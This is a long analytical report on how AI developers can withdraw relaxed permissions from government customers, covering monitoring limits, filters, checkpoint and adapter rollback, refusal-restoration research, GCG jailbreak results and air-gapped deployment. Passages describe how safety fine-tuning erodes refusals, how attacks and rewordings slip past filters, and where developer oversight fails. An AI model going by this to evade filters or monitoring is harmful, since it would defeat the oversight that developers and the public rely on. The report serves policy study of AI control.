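A developer has to detect misuse before it can revoke a permission because of it. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Some customers obtain "zero data retention", under which the company doesn't keep this content after processing a request. Automatic filters can still score each request as it arrives, but nobody at the company can compare it with earlier ones.

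Developers have started to make relaxed access conditional on being able to see how their models are used. When OpenAI released an earlier permissive model in April 2026, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that access might come with limits for zero-retention customers. This applied particularly to customers using third-party platforms, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose of a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since said that companies will be able to keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

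OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, without the text. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer can look up the full alert in its own records and choose to share those records in an appeal. Zero-retention projects generally need Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model.

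This might suit an agency that can't let outsiders read its prompts, but the signal is weak evidence for revoking a permission. OpenAI could not tell from an alert about exploit development, for example, whether the agency was attacking a network or testing its own. The company would have to restrict the agency on suspicion or wait for it to explain.

A developer may not be able to monitor how its model is used in a classified region. Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's risk scores, and the District Court found that it cannot see the Department of War's prompts either. A developer without this access learns of misuse only if someone reports it.

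### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

Microsoft faced a similar situation in August 2025, when the Guardian reported on 6 August that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. The company announced a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's services on 25 September, the date given in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

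In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not looked at the ministry's content, because of its privacy commitments to customers. Reviewers instead used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain itself.

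Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. This was fairly selective, though it ended access to whole services rather than restoring a refusal in a model. Microsoft was also enforcing its ordinary terms, since it had not granted the unit an exception for mass surveillance. The case shows that a large supplier can switch off part of a defence ministry's service on its own when it controls the accounts.

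Microsoft's cut-off came seven weeks after the first article, but Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article, according to the Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. If the unit did move the data to Amazon under Project Nimbus, the reported terms of that contract would prevent Amazon from cutting off access as Microsoft did.

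Disabling the subscriptions could stop later use of Microsoft's services, but it could not undo analysis the unit had already done or retrieve recordings it had copied elsewhere. Similarly, if an agency has saved a language model's description of a network's weaknesses, withdrawing the permission doesn't remove the description from the agency's files.

### The CDC and the fear of a sudden refusal

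A developer can also loosen restrictions after delivery, as Anthropic and its partners did in 2025 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court did not record which settings they changed. The work seems to have been more than a quick edit, since Anthropic still described the problem as "almost resolved" in an email during its later talks with the Department of War.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode against Anthropic. The District Court found no sign that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or negligent, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The episode matters for revocation because the developer and its partners could change what an agency got from a model already in service. If they did this through settings, they could presumably reverse it the same way.

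Military customers worry that a hosted model could stop working for them during a fight. Emil Michael of the Department of War said he had asked himself what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in a future conflict (Fortune, 2026). He was concerned about ordinary outages as well as deliberate changes. An agency that shares his concern has good reason to ask for fixed settings, advance notice of changes or control over the filters, all of which make it harder for the developer to revoke a permission quickly.

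### Withdrawals of trusted access in 2026

OpenAI has withdrawn Daybreak permissions from individual users, mostly for administrative reasons. People who joined as individuals must protect their accounts with a physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing users a deadline of 1 October 2026. Revocation is selective, so someone who no longer meets the requirement can lose the permission but keeps their ChatGPT account and saved chats.

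OpenAI also removed Daybreak Blue from a group of individual users after correcting an error in its identity checks. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, without promising approval. In the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reported losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, but OpenAI's published rules also say that support staff cannot override a verification decision, so restoring a permission may take much longer than removing it.

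These cases involve individuals who depended on OpenAI's standard terms. An agency with a negotiated contract and an account manager would be in a stronger position to object. Organisations also go through a separate approval process, in which OpenAI verifies the business and then decides which tier it may use.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was faster but far less selective. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that the company took both models offline only days after releasing them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable was still unavailable two weeks later. All users lost access, although the directive applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic may not have had a reliable way to identify them. A developer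 can withdraw a permission from a group only if its account records identify the group's members.

### What OpenAI and Google can still change

By its own description, OpenAI runs the safety stack for the models it provides to the Department of War, so it should be able to tighten their settings. OpenAI also says it does not supply "guardrails off" models. If the models still have their normal safety training, a restored filter would back up their own refusals. OpenAI delivers the models only through the cloud, so the department doesn't run them on devices in the field, where OpenAI could not update a filter remotely.

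OpenAI has not explained how a new classifier reaches a classified network or who must approve it first. The Department of War and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it. If they also test OpenAI's classifiers, OpenAI could have to wait weeks for permission to install a stricter one.

OpenAI also says that this arrangement lets it verify independently that the department respects the company's limits, including the one on mass domestic surveillance. A filter that scores one request at a time could not easily detect such surveillance, because a request to summarise one person's travel records might be part of a lawful investigation or one of a million such requests. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to see patterns of use over time, and it has not said whether its systems on the classified network can track them.

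OpenAI's staff with security clearances might fill part of that gap. Engineers who work alongside the department could learn what it uses the model for, notice a problem and explain to colleagues why a filter needs to change. The company says its safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop" too, but it has not said whether they can read prompts, stop a use or report what they see to colleagues without clearance. If they can only advise, they help OpenAI notice a problem but give it no extra power to act.

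Anthropic's Dario Amodei was much harsher. According to the District Court, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company was losing. Still, OpenAI has not published the technical details outsiders would need to check its claims.

Under the terms that Axios relayed, if Google loosens a filter at the government's request, tightening it again is technically easy, because the change is in the settings and Google's engineers know how they made it. If Google discovered that a loosened filter was letting through dangerous material, it could restore the filter, but only until the department objected. To keep the filter restored after that, Google would need an exception in the contract, such as a right to keep a filter in place while both sides investigate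 an incident.

### Withdrawing cyber analysis through the settings

In the test case, assume first that the developer runs the government variant on its own servers and has the legal right to withdraw cyber analysis.

If the agency keeps its cyber work in a separate project, as Daybreak customers can, the developer can remove that project's access to the variant and send its requests to the commercial model. This would take minutes. But the variant would still answer cyber questions from the translation project, because its weights would not have changed. Analysts could keep the permission by moving their work there.

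The developer would therefore also need a filter in front of the variant for every remaining project. Some of the agency's ordinary work would trigger it. For example, a classified report about a break-in may describe hostile code in detail, and a summary of it could look like cyber analysis. The developer could reduce the disruption by sending suspicious requests to the commercial model instead of blocking them. That model could probably summarise such a report, though it might refuse some classified material that the variant would accept.

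The developer could change the account permission at once, but building a good filter would take longer. To set the filter's threshold sensibly, the developer would need realistic examples of the agency's translation and planning work, which the agency might not be willing or allowed to share. Without them, the developer would have to guess at a threshold and adjust it as complaints came in.

The new settings would apply to every request sent to the developer's servers, so no forgotten installation could keep the old ones. The developer could test the new settings by sending its own cyber questions through an account with the same permissions. This would show whether the filter blocks those questions, but without logs or alerts the developer could not tell whether analysts had found a wording that still worked.

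If a cloud partner runs the variant, the developer has to ask the partner to remove the permission and install the filter. The partner may want the agency's consent first, and the agency would rather keep the permission.

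## Retraining or replacing the model

A filter in front of a government variant can block cyber questions, but the variant itself would still answer any that reached it. To make the variant itself refuse, the developer needs a different set of weights. It can go back to a stricter version it kept, remove the add-on that relaxed the refusals, if it is separable, or train the refusals back in. In each case, someone must then test, accept and install the replacement weights.

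A programmer can correct conventional software by rewriting one faulty function and leaving the rest of the program alone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude models can't be updated in this way. Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Researchers can alter a model's weights by calculation, without training, but the result is still a new version that may behave differently in untested ways.

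### Going back to earlier weights

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in its training. If the developer kept the checkpoint from just before it trained the model to refuse less, it can restore the earlier refusals by delivering that copy. This is the most predictable method because the developer has probably tested the checkpoint already.

The disadvantage of restoring an earlier checkpoint is that the model loses everything it learned afterwards. Suppose the developer trained the variant first to work with classified documents and then to do cyber analysis. The developer can revoke only the cyber analysis permission by restoring the checkpoint between those two stages. If it taught both skills at once, or cyber analysis first, no checkpoint works well with classified documents and still refuses cyber analysis. The developer could still fall back on its commercial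 model, but the agency would then get refusals on classified material too.

An adapter avoids some of this loss because it keeps the new training apart from the original weights. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer leaves a matrix of weights, W, as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then runs on

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 65,536 numbers in total. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Subtracting it again gives

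W' − BA = W + BA − BA = W

Removing B and A restores the original weights and the original refusals. If the developer has stored B and A in a separate file, it can restore the weights exactly by no longer loading that file. If it has merged them into W, subtracting their product can leave tiny rounding differences, so it is better to go back to a saved copy of W.

Subtracting the adapter BA does not restore the original weights W if the developer merged it and then trained the whole model further. If that training changed the weights by D, subtracting BA leaves W + D. Because the training happened while the relaxation was in place, D may encode some of the same willingness to answer. Nobody has run W + D before, so the developer would have to test it like any new model.

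An adapter can also only be removed whole. If the developer trained one adapter for cyber analysis and another for classified documents, it may be able to remove the first and keep the second. If it trained a single adapter for both, it has to keep or remove both together. The District Court found that each new Claude model completely replaces the last, which suggests that Anthropic delivers whole models to the Department of War, not removable adapters.

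### Training refusals back in

If neither a checkpoint nor an adapter meets the developer's needs, the developer can retrain the variant. The training data pairs requests the model should refuse with refusals, and includes ordinary tasks so that the model doesn't forget how to do them.

Researchers have studied how to restore refusals mainly because further training often weakens them, even when the training data are harmless. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models want a cheap way to reverse this. It may be cheap because the mechanisms behind the refusals are still in the model. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, examined four models trained for step-by-step reasoning and concluded that this training had masked the original safety mechanisms without removing them.

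Early repair methods worked directly on the weights. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared a model's weights before and after its original safety training to find the directions in which that training had moved each layer. Where a later adapter departed too far from those directions, they kept only the part of it that lay along them. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) described RESTA, in which they trained a safe model to answer harmful questions, subtracted its new weights from the old ones, and added half of the difference to the model they wanted to repair. A third method, Antidote, is applied after fine-tuning and removes the weights identified as responsible for harmful answers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this timing makes it largely insensitive to the customer's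 training settings.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that a single example could be enough. They trained damaged models ten times on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. This took a minute or two for a model with 7 billion weights. They explain the result by showing that training on one refusal pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on many.

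*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) prepares the repair in advance. The researchers alternate between training a copy of the model on harmful and ordinary examples, which damages it a little further each time, and training an adapter to restore the damaged copy's refusals while preserving its ordinary skills. They then discard the copy and keep the adapter, which they can add to any model a customer has fine-tuned from the same original.

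*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that edits a fine-tuned model's weights without training. It records the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction, r, associated with refusal. It then edits the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer that would have produced the output h produces h + βr instead. β depends on how closely h resembles the outputs that harmful prompts produce, so the edit should push strongly towards refusal on harmful prompts and hardly at all on others.

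The table gives one or two results for each method. "Before" refers to the damaged model and "after" to the repaired one.

| Method | Tested by | Model and the data that weakened its refusals | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Useful ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 95.8%, 3.0% | Chat score out of 10: 4.5, 6.3 |
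| RESTA | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, adapters for languages, coding and maths | 18.6%, 5.1% | Mostly kept |
| Antidote | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries | 15.4%, 10.8% | Query score: 99.4, 92.5 |
| One example | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, database queries and 100 harmful examples | 96.7%, 0% | Query score: 97.3, 97.1 |
| Ten examples | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, database queries | 12.4%, 0% | Query score: 100, 99.8 |
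| TRACE | Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, maths problems and 500 harmful examples | 99%, 0% | Maths problems solved: 59%, 57% |
| SPECTRA | Chhabra and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, financial data | 71.8%, 7.0% (financial requests) | Yes-or-no questions answered correctly: 91%, 86% |

Apart from the Antidote figures, every row comes from the people who invented the method. Independent tests would probably show worse results. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmful examples and tried the older repairs, the model gave safe answers 13% of the time after the one-example method, 8% after RESTA and 23% after Safe LoRA. TRACE reached 100%. Zhang and colleagues had reported full recovery after the same number of harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful data and different automatic judges, which may explain part of the gap, and Li's team had its own method to promote.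 The results differ too much for a developer to rely on either without repeating the test on its own model.

Stronger repairs can also ruin a model for ordinary work. In the same paper, a RESTA setting strong enough to make 74% of answers safe on one customer's model cut the score of another customer's dialogue summaries from 50 to 6. In its inventors' own tests, Safe LoRA did less damage, lowering Llama-3-8B's chat score from 5.9 to 5.1.

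For a government variant, the bigger problem is that these methods aim to restore all refusals together. Zhang and colleagues trained a damaged model on a single refusal about malware, and the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 95% to 16% on a test that covered many other subjects. This helps a developer that wants every refusal back, but one that wants to withdraw only cyber analysis might find that the model has also become reluctant to discuss weapons in a classified report. The developer could counter this by training on examples of work that should continue, but the studies in the table did not try to restore one refusal while leaving another relaxed.

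Most of the models in these studies are also small and openly available, with 7 to 9 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues repaired larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion weights, and GPT-4.1, whose refusals had weakened only slightly. The medical, legal and financial models that Chhabra and colleagues repaired are the closest to a government variant because they were trained for a profession, but they had lost their refusals by accident. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to refuse less. Restoring refusals in a model like that may be harder, since complying with requests is part of what it was trained to do well.

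### Testing a restored refusal

To confirm that a refusal has been restored, the developer has to send the new model many prompts and count the ones it answers when it should refuse. The developer can't confirm this by inspecting the weights.

Suppose the developer sends 300 independent prompts and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it smaller still. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for prompts of this kind is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound. The zeros that Zhang and colleagues report come from 330 prompts, so they are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

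A rate of 1% may still be too high. At that rate, an agency that sends 200 cyber requests a day would get two answers a day on average. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but 300 rewordings of the same ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 300.

More importantly, the bound doesn't cover other kinds of prompt. Chhabra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained on legal texts. It refused all 100 plain harmful requests both before and after the repair, so a developer that tested only plain requests would have found no problem at either stage. They then used GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt so that the model complies. The attack succeeded 66% of the time before the repair and 43% after it.

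For cyber analysis, the developer would need separate sets of a few hundred prompts each for direct questions, questions split into harmless-looking parts, requests in other languages, and long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

It also has to check that the model still does the rest of its work. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches a model to react to particular wording in the harmful examples, so it later refuses harmless requests that share the wording. A model that has learned to refuse questions about exploits might refuse to translate a news article that mentions one. Chhabra and colleagues found that mistaken refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, but they tested 1,000 general-purpose instructions, few of which would resemble a forbidden request. The hard cases for an agency are requests that do, such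 as one to summarize a classified report on a break-in. Li and colleagues left such borderline judgements to future work.

### The customer's tests, acceptance and rollback

Retraining a model does not revoke its relaxed permissions while the old weights remain in use. When the model runs outside the developer's own servers, the customer or its cloud provider usually decides whether to replace them.

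According to the District Court, the Department of War and its cloud providers test new Claude models before use by giving them prompts that imitate real work and comparing their answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

These tests would probably expose a restored refusal, because a model that used to take hostile code apart and now declines would do badly on any realistic cyber prompt. The department also has reasons to look closely at changes between versions. In the memorandum that justified the supply chain designation, Emil Michael warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The court noted that the government's record did not discuss why testing before deployment would fail to catch this. Because of this testing, a developer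 that wants to restore a refusal can't count on the change going unnoticed and should announce it.

If the agency dislikes the new version, it can decline it, and it may have contractual grounds to do so. The government's standard commercial terms have long allowed it to test what a contractor delivers and to demand a replacement for anything that doesn't conform to the contract. If cyber analysis is part of what the agency bought, a model that refuses to do it arguably doesn't conform.

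An agency that installs the new version can still go back to the old one. Organisations that run important software normally keep the previous version so that they can return to it quickly if the new one causes trouble. Loading the old weights would bring back every answer the developer wanted to stop. The agency could even run both versions, using the new one for translation and the old one for cyber analysis.

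A developer could ask for a contract term requiring the agency to delete the old weights within, say, 30 days of accepting new ones. The agency might confirm the deletion in writing, but a developer without access to the system couldn't check the backups. Since a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, a forgotten copy would still answer the same questions years later.

The developer can use newer models as an incentive, because agencies want better translation, fewer mistakes and the ability to handle longer documents. If the developer restores the refusal in its next major version, an agency has to give up the permission to get these improvements, or keep an ageing model for the sake of one task. It might give up the permission if cyber analysis is a small part of its work. An agency that depends on the permission would have good reason to wait, or to ask another developer for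 a model with both the improvements and the permission.

### Replacing the variant that does cyber analysis

In the test case, we assume that the developer has the right to withdraw cyber analysis, that it trained the variant on all its tasks in one round, and that a cloud partner runs the model for the agency.

The commercial model is then the only stricter checkpoint, and it would refuse some of the agency's classified work. There is also no separate adapter to subtract, so the developer has to retrain the variant on refusals of cyber requests, along with many examples of the work that should continue. The developer could make up reports about break-ins to train on, but only the agency has the real ones.

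The developer can produce this retrained version alone. Training may take little time, judging by the small models. Testing would take much longer, because the developer has to try several kinds of cyber request and many harmless tasks that look similar. If the retrained version refuses too many requests for summaries, the developer has to adjust the training examples and test everything again.

After that, the partner and the agency run their own evaluations on their own schedule. The agency would rather keep the permission, so it has little reason to hurry, and it can refuse the new version. If it accepts, the partner must replace the weights in every installation. The developer can test its own copy before delivery, but it would need the partner's cooperation to learn which version the agency is running.

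If the developer hosted the variant itself, it could load the new weights without anyone's approval, though the contract might require it to give notice or keep a fixed version available. It could also keep a filter in front of the retrained model to catch some of the requests the model should refuse but doesn't.

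## Models installed in air-gapped and on-premises systems

Once a model runs on an air-gapped system, the developer has no access to it and can revoke a relaxed permission only by asking the people who operate the system to make the change. An administrator at the agency has direct access and can block an account, add a filter or delete the weights within minutes.

### What an air gap removes

To deliver a model to such a system, the developer would normally encrypt the weights and digitally sign them so the recipient can check that nobody has altered the files. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Staff with security clearances scan the drive for malicious code, carry it inside and load the files onto the servers. From then on, every prompt and answer stays on equipment that the operator controls.

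When a model is installed on an air-gapped system, the developer loses several kinds of contact that software companies normally rely on. For example, engineers often log in to a customer's servers to fix a fault, but they can't connect remotely to an air-gapped system. They have to visit in person and can access only what the operator allows.

The developer also stops receiving usage reports. The installed software can still count prompts, record errors and score requests for signs of misuse, but these records stay on the customer's system unless the operator reviews and exports them.

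Many programs contact their developer's licence server from time to time and shut down if the customer's licence has ended. This check would always fail behind an air gap, so the developer has to remove it or supply a licence file that the program reads locally. The file can contain an expiry date, but the developer has to choose it before delivery.

Finally, the developer can't push updates to an air-gapped system. Someone has to decide to bring in a new filter, whereas software on a connected system can fetch one overnight without anyone at the customer noticing.

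Even if an on-premises system has an internet connection, the customer can block remote login, reporting and updates with one firewall rule and keep using the model.

Some secure sites install a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. An inward-pointing diode could let the developer deliver new filters automatically but would block usage reports, while an outward-pointing one could let the site send the developer a daily count of suspicious prompts but would block updates. A developer whose model will run in a "disconnected" system should therefore ask which directions are blocked.

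### Updates that the customer brings in

A developer cannot update an air-gapped model on its own, but the customer can replace the model whenever it chooses to bring in a new version. In the California case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department of War did not dispute that it controls when it deploys future Claude models.

If the customer agrees to a stricter version, the delay depends on how often its staff import software. Most operators already have to import security patches for the surrounding programs, and they could import a new filter at the same time. A filter is also much smaller than a full set of weights and probably quicker to examine.

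Once a new version is inside a classified network, it may spread quickly. Such a network can connect many sites while staying separate from the internet, so an administrator could install the new version at all of them from one place. But a laptop in the field or a server on a ship might not connect for weeks, and someone would have to update it separately.

### What the court found about Claude Gov

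Most of what the public knows about Claude Gov after delivery comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Partners host Claude Gov, but Anthropic has no more access to it than if it were air-gapped. The District Court relied on Ramasamy's account in finding that deployed models are static, meaning they do not change or degrade by themselves, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" them. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts or risk scores, or enforce its own usage policy by technical means.

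Anthropic's lawyers, Mongan and colleagues, told the appeals court in Washington in their brief that the company's staff cannot log in to a department system to modify or disable a running model, or operate the classifiers or other monitoring that runs alongside it. Anthropic can influence the model's behaviour only before the department puts it to use.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it posed no threat. But the government had strong reason to contradict it and largely did not. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's role is limited to supplying the model, and the District Court described the evidence that the company cannot control deployed models as "unrebutted". The government's lawyers cited Ramasamy's description of how the department tests new models. The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended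 intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

In his March memorandum, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain "backdoors". By the August ruling, the government had backed away from its earlier claim of backdoor access. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

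However, the government still claimed that Anthropic had some influence over its models after delivery. In a later declaration for the Washington case, Michael listed ways he believed the company could affect them, and he referred to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Mongan and colleagues replied that such engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department let them in, and would then work under its supervision. If that is right, an engineer could install a stricter filter at the department's request but not on the company's behalf.

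In the California case, the government also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before handing it over. Anthropic's lack of access after deployment does not address that concern. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude when it upheld the parallel designation.

A deployed model is static, so its relaxations and remaining refusals stay as they were on the day of delivery. The department doesn't have to worry that a change by Anthropic will make Claude Gov start refusing requests during an operation, but Anthropic also cannot withdraw a relaxation it regrets.

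A disagreement about the contract talks shows how little a usage policy can do on its own in this setting. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. If the department had agreed to this and then not called, the model would have given the same answer, and Anthropic would have had no record that the call was missing.

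Anthropic lacks access because of how the department and its partners set up the system, not because of an inherent property of Claude. Mongan and colleagues described the lack of access as a fact about "existing arrangements". The department and its partners could have given Anthropic a daily report of risk scores, or allowed it to supply filter updates on a fixed schedule. After the dispute of 2026, few military customers are likely to offer a developer such access.

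### Los Alamos, Google Distributed Cloud and open weights

Other developers have placed models inside government systems, on terms that differ mainly in who holds the weights and the decryption keys.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine, and Los Alamos later moved it to a classified network. Running the model there requires a working copy of the weights on the laboratory's equipment. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, by contrast, allows only cloud deployment.

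OpenAI said its researchers with security clearances would help review proposed uses at the laboratories and advise on safety. But if the laboratory administers Venado and holds the decryption keys, OpenAI would need the laboratory's help to remove or replace the model. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would hold the keys, or whether the installed model would refuse less than the commercial one.

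Google's arrangement lets a customer hold a model's weights without being able to read them. Google Distributed Cloud is a set of servers and software that runs in the customer's building, and one version works without a connection to Google or the internet. Google made its Gemini models generally available on that version in August 2025. The customer, Google or a contractor can operate the system.

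The servers use a feature of Nvidia's processors called confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted on the drives, and the hardware decrypts them only inside a protected area of the processor, after checking that approved software is running. An administrator can send prompts to the model but should not be able to copy the decrypted weights. If the protection works as designed, the agency can't move Gemini to another machine or retrain it to refuse less.

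This would help Google keep count of the copies, but not revoke a relaxation. The keys must be in the building for the model to start, and Google has no connection through which to withdraw them. If Google's own staff operate the system, they could presumably switch the model off by hand, but they would be on the customer's premises, under its security rules, and would probably need its permission to enter the room.

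Customers can run a model with openly released weights without a key from the developer. Meta's licence for its Llama models normally forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The exception relaxed only the usage policy, so if Meta ended it, every agency's copy would keep working and give the same answers as before. If Meta terminates a user's rights for a breach, the licence requires the user to delete the model, but Meta can't check that the user has done so.

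Some open licences give the developer no right to withdraw permissions. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants copyright permissions irrevocably to anyone who follows its terms. OpenAI can release future models on stricter terms, but an agency that has already downloaded gpt-oss may lawfully keep it, retrain it and run it offline indefinitely.

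### How long it took to remove Claude

The removal of Claude from federal systems after President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 shows how long a withdrawal can take even when the customer wants it. Most of the dates in the table come from agency records that the District Court summarised.

| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for other agencies | 27 February |
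| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model | 28 February |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude until further guidance | 3 March |
| Department of the Treasury | Announced on 2 March that it was ending all use | No longer available by the end of that week |
| Department of War | Ordered removal within 180 days on 5 March | Announced on 5 October that use had ceased |

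The civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly because many of their staff used it through a central platform or an ordinary internet connection. An administrator could block that access without changing the model. The agencies took longer to find out what depended on Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

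Agencies also had to deal with contractors' work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause projects it funded that used Anthropic's AI. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

Access also returned quickly. On 26 March, the District Court issued an injunction against the president's order. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the start of March, but by about mid-April news outlets reported that it had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

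The injunction did not require the Department of War to keep Claude, and the department continued the phase-out under the second designation. The 180-day phase-out period ended on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted him as adding that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates, is the department's main platform for organising intelligence and other data.

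On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". This was 220 days after the president's order and 34 days after the department's own deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the department gave the same statement to a trade publication.

*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's republication of a BBC report, says the BBC had asked about Claude because several people told its reporters that the department still used it widely. They said the department was using Claude as recently as the week before the statement for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran. Several sources also said that Claude was embedded in Maven.

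This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Palantir may have made another model the default in Maven while leaving Claude available for some tasks. The BBC's sources may also have been describing Maven before the change, since the report doesn't date that detail precisely. Neither account settles the matter, because Michael had an interest in showing progress and several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously. Michael also did not define what he was counting, and ninety per cent of user accounts could have moved while the most demanding tenth of the work had not.

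Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, blamed the slow removal on how deeply Claude was built into Maven. AI models are "not just plug and play", she told the BBC. An analyst's tool may contain instructions tailored to one model and software that relies on its answers being in a particular format. When engineers replace the model, they have to adjust and retest both.

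The department also needed a replacement for Claude. Michael acknowledged that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A former senior defence official told the BBC that, when Hegseth gave the order, there was concern about moving to OpenAI and other suppliers. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, which made it a particularly bad time to take a working tool away from intelligence analysts. One of the BBC's sources said that employees kept using Anthropic's models throughout the dispute, including Mythos, which Anthropic announced only in April.

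The seven months are therefore a better measure of how long it takes to replace Claude than of how long it takes to switch it off. Deleting the weights would have taken very little time, but the department wanted its analysts to keep working. An agency that depends on a relaxed model will probably keep it until it has a substitute, even if the agency accepts the developer's right to withdraw it. An agency that disputes the withdrawal has even less reason to hurry.

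### Deletion and what can prove it

The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Its March order required components to remove the products from all systems and networks, but the department did not announce that anyone had destroyed the weights. An unused model can remain on a backup drive, and anyone with the right equipment and any necessary keys could start it again.

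Contracts usually include a return-or-destroy clause, which requires the customer to return or destroy the developer's material when the agreement ends, and often to confirm in writing that it has done so. Returning a drive achieves little if the customer has already copied the files. Government security rules also normally require drives that have held classified data to stay inside the facility until they are destroyed, so the developer of a classified model can expect only a certificate of destruction.

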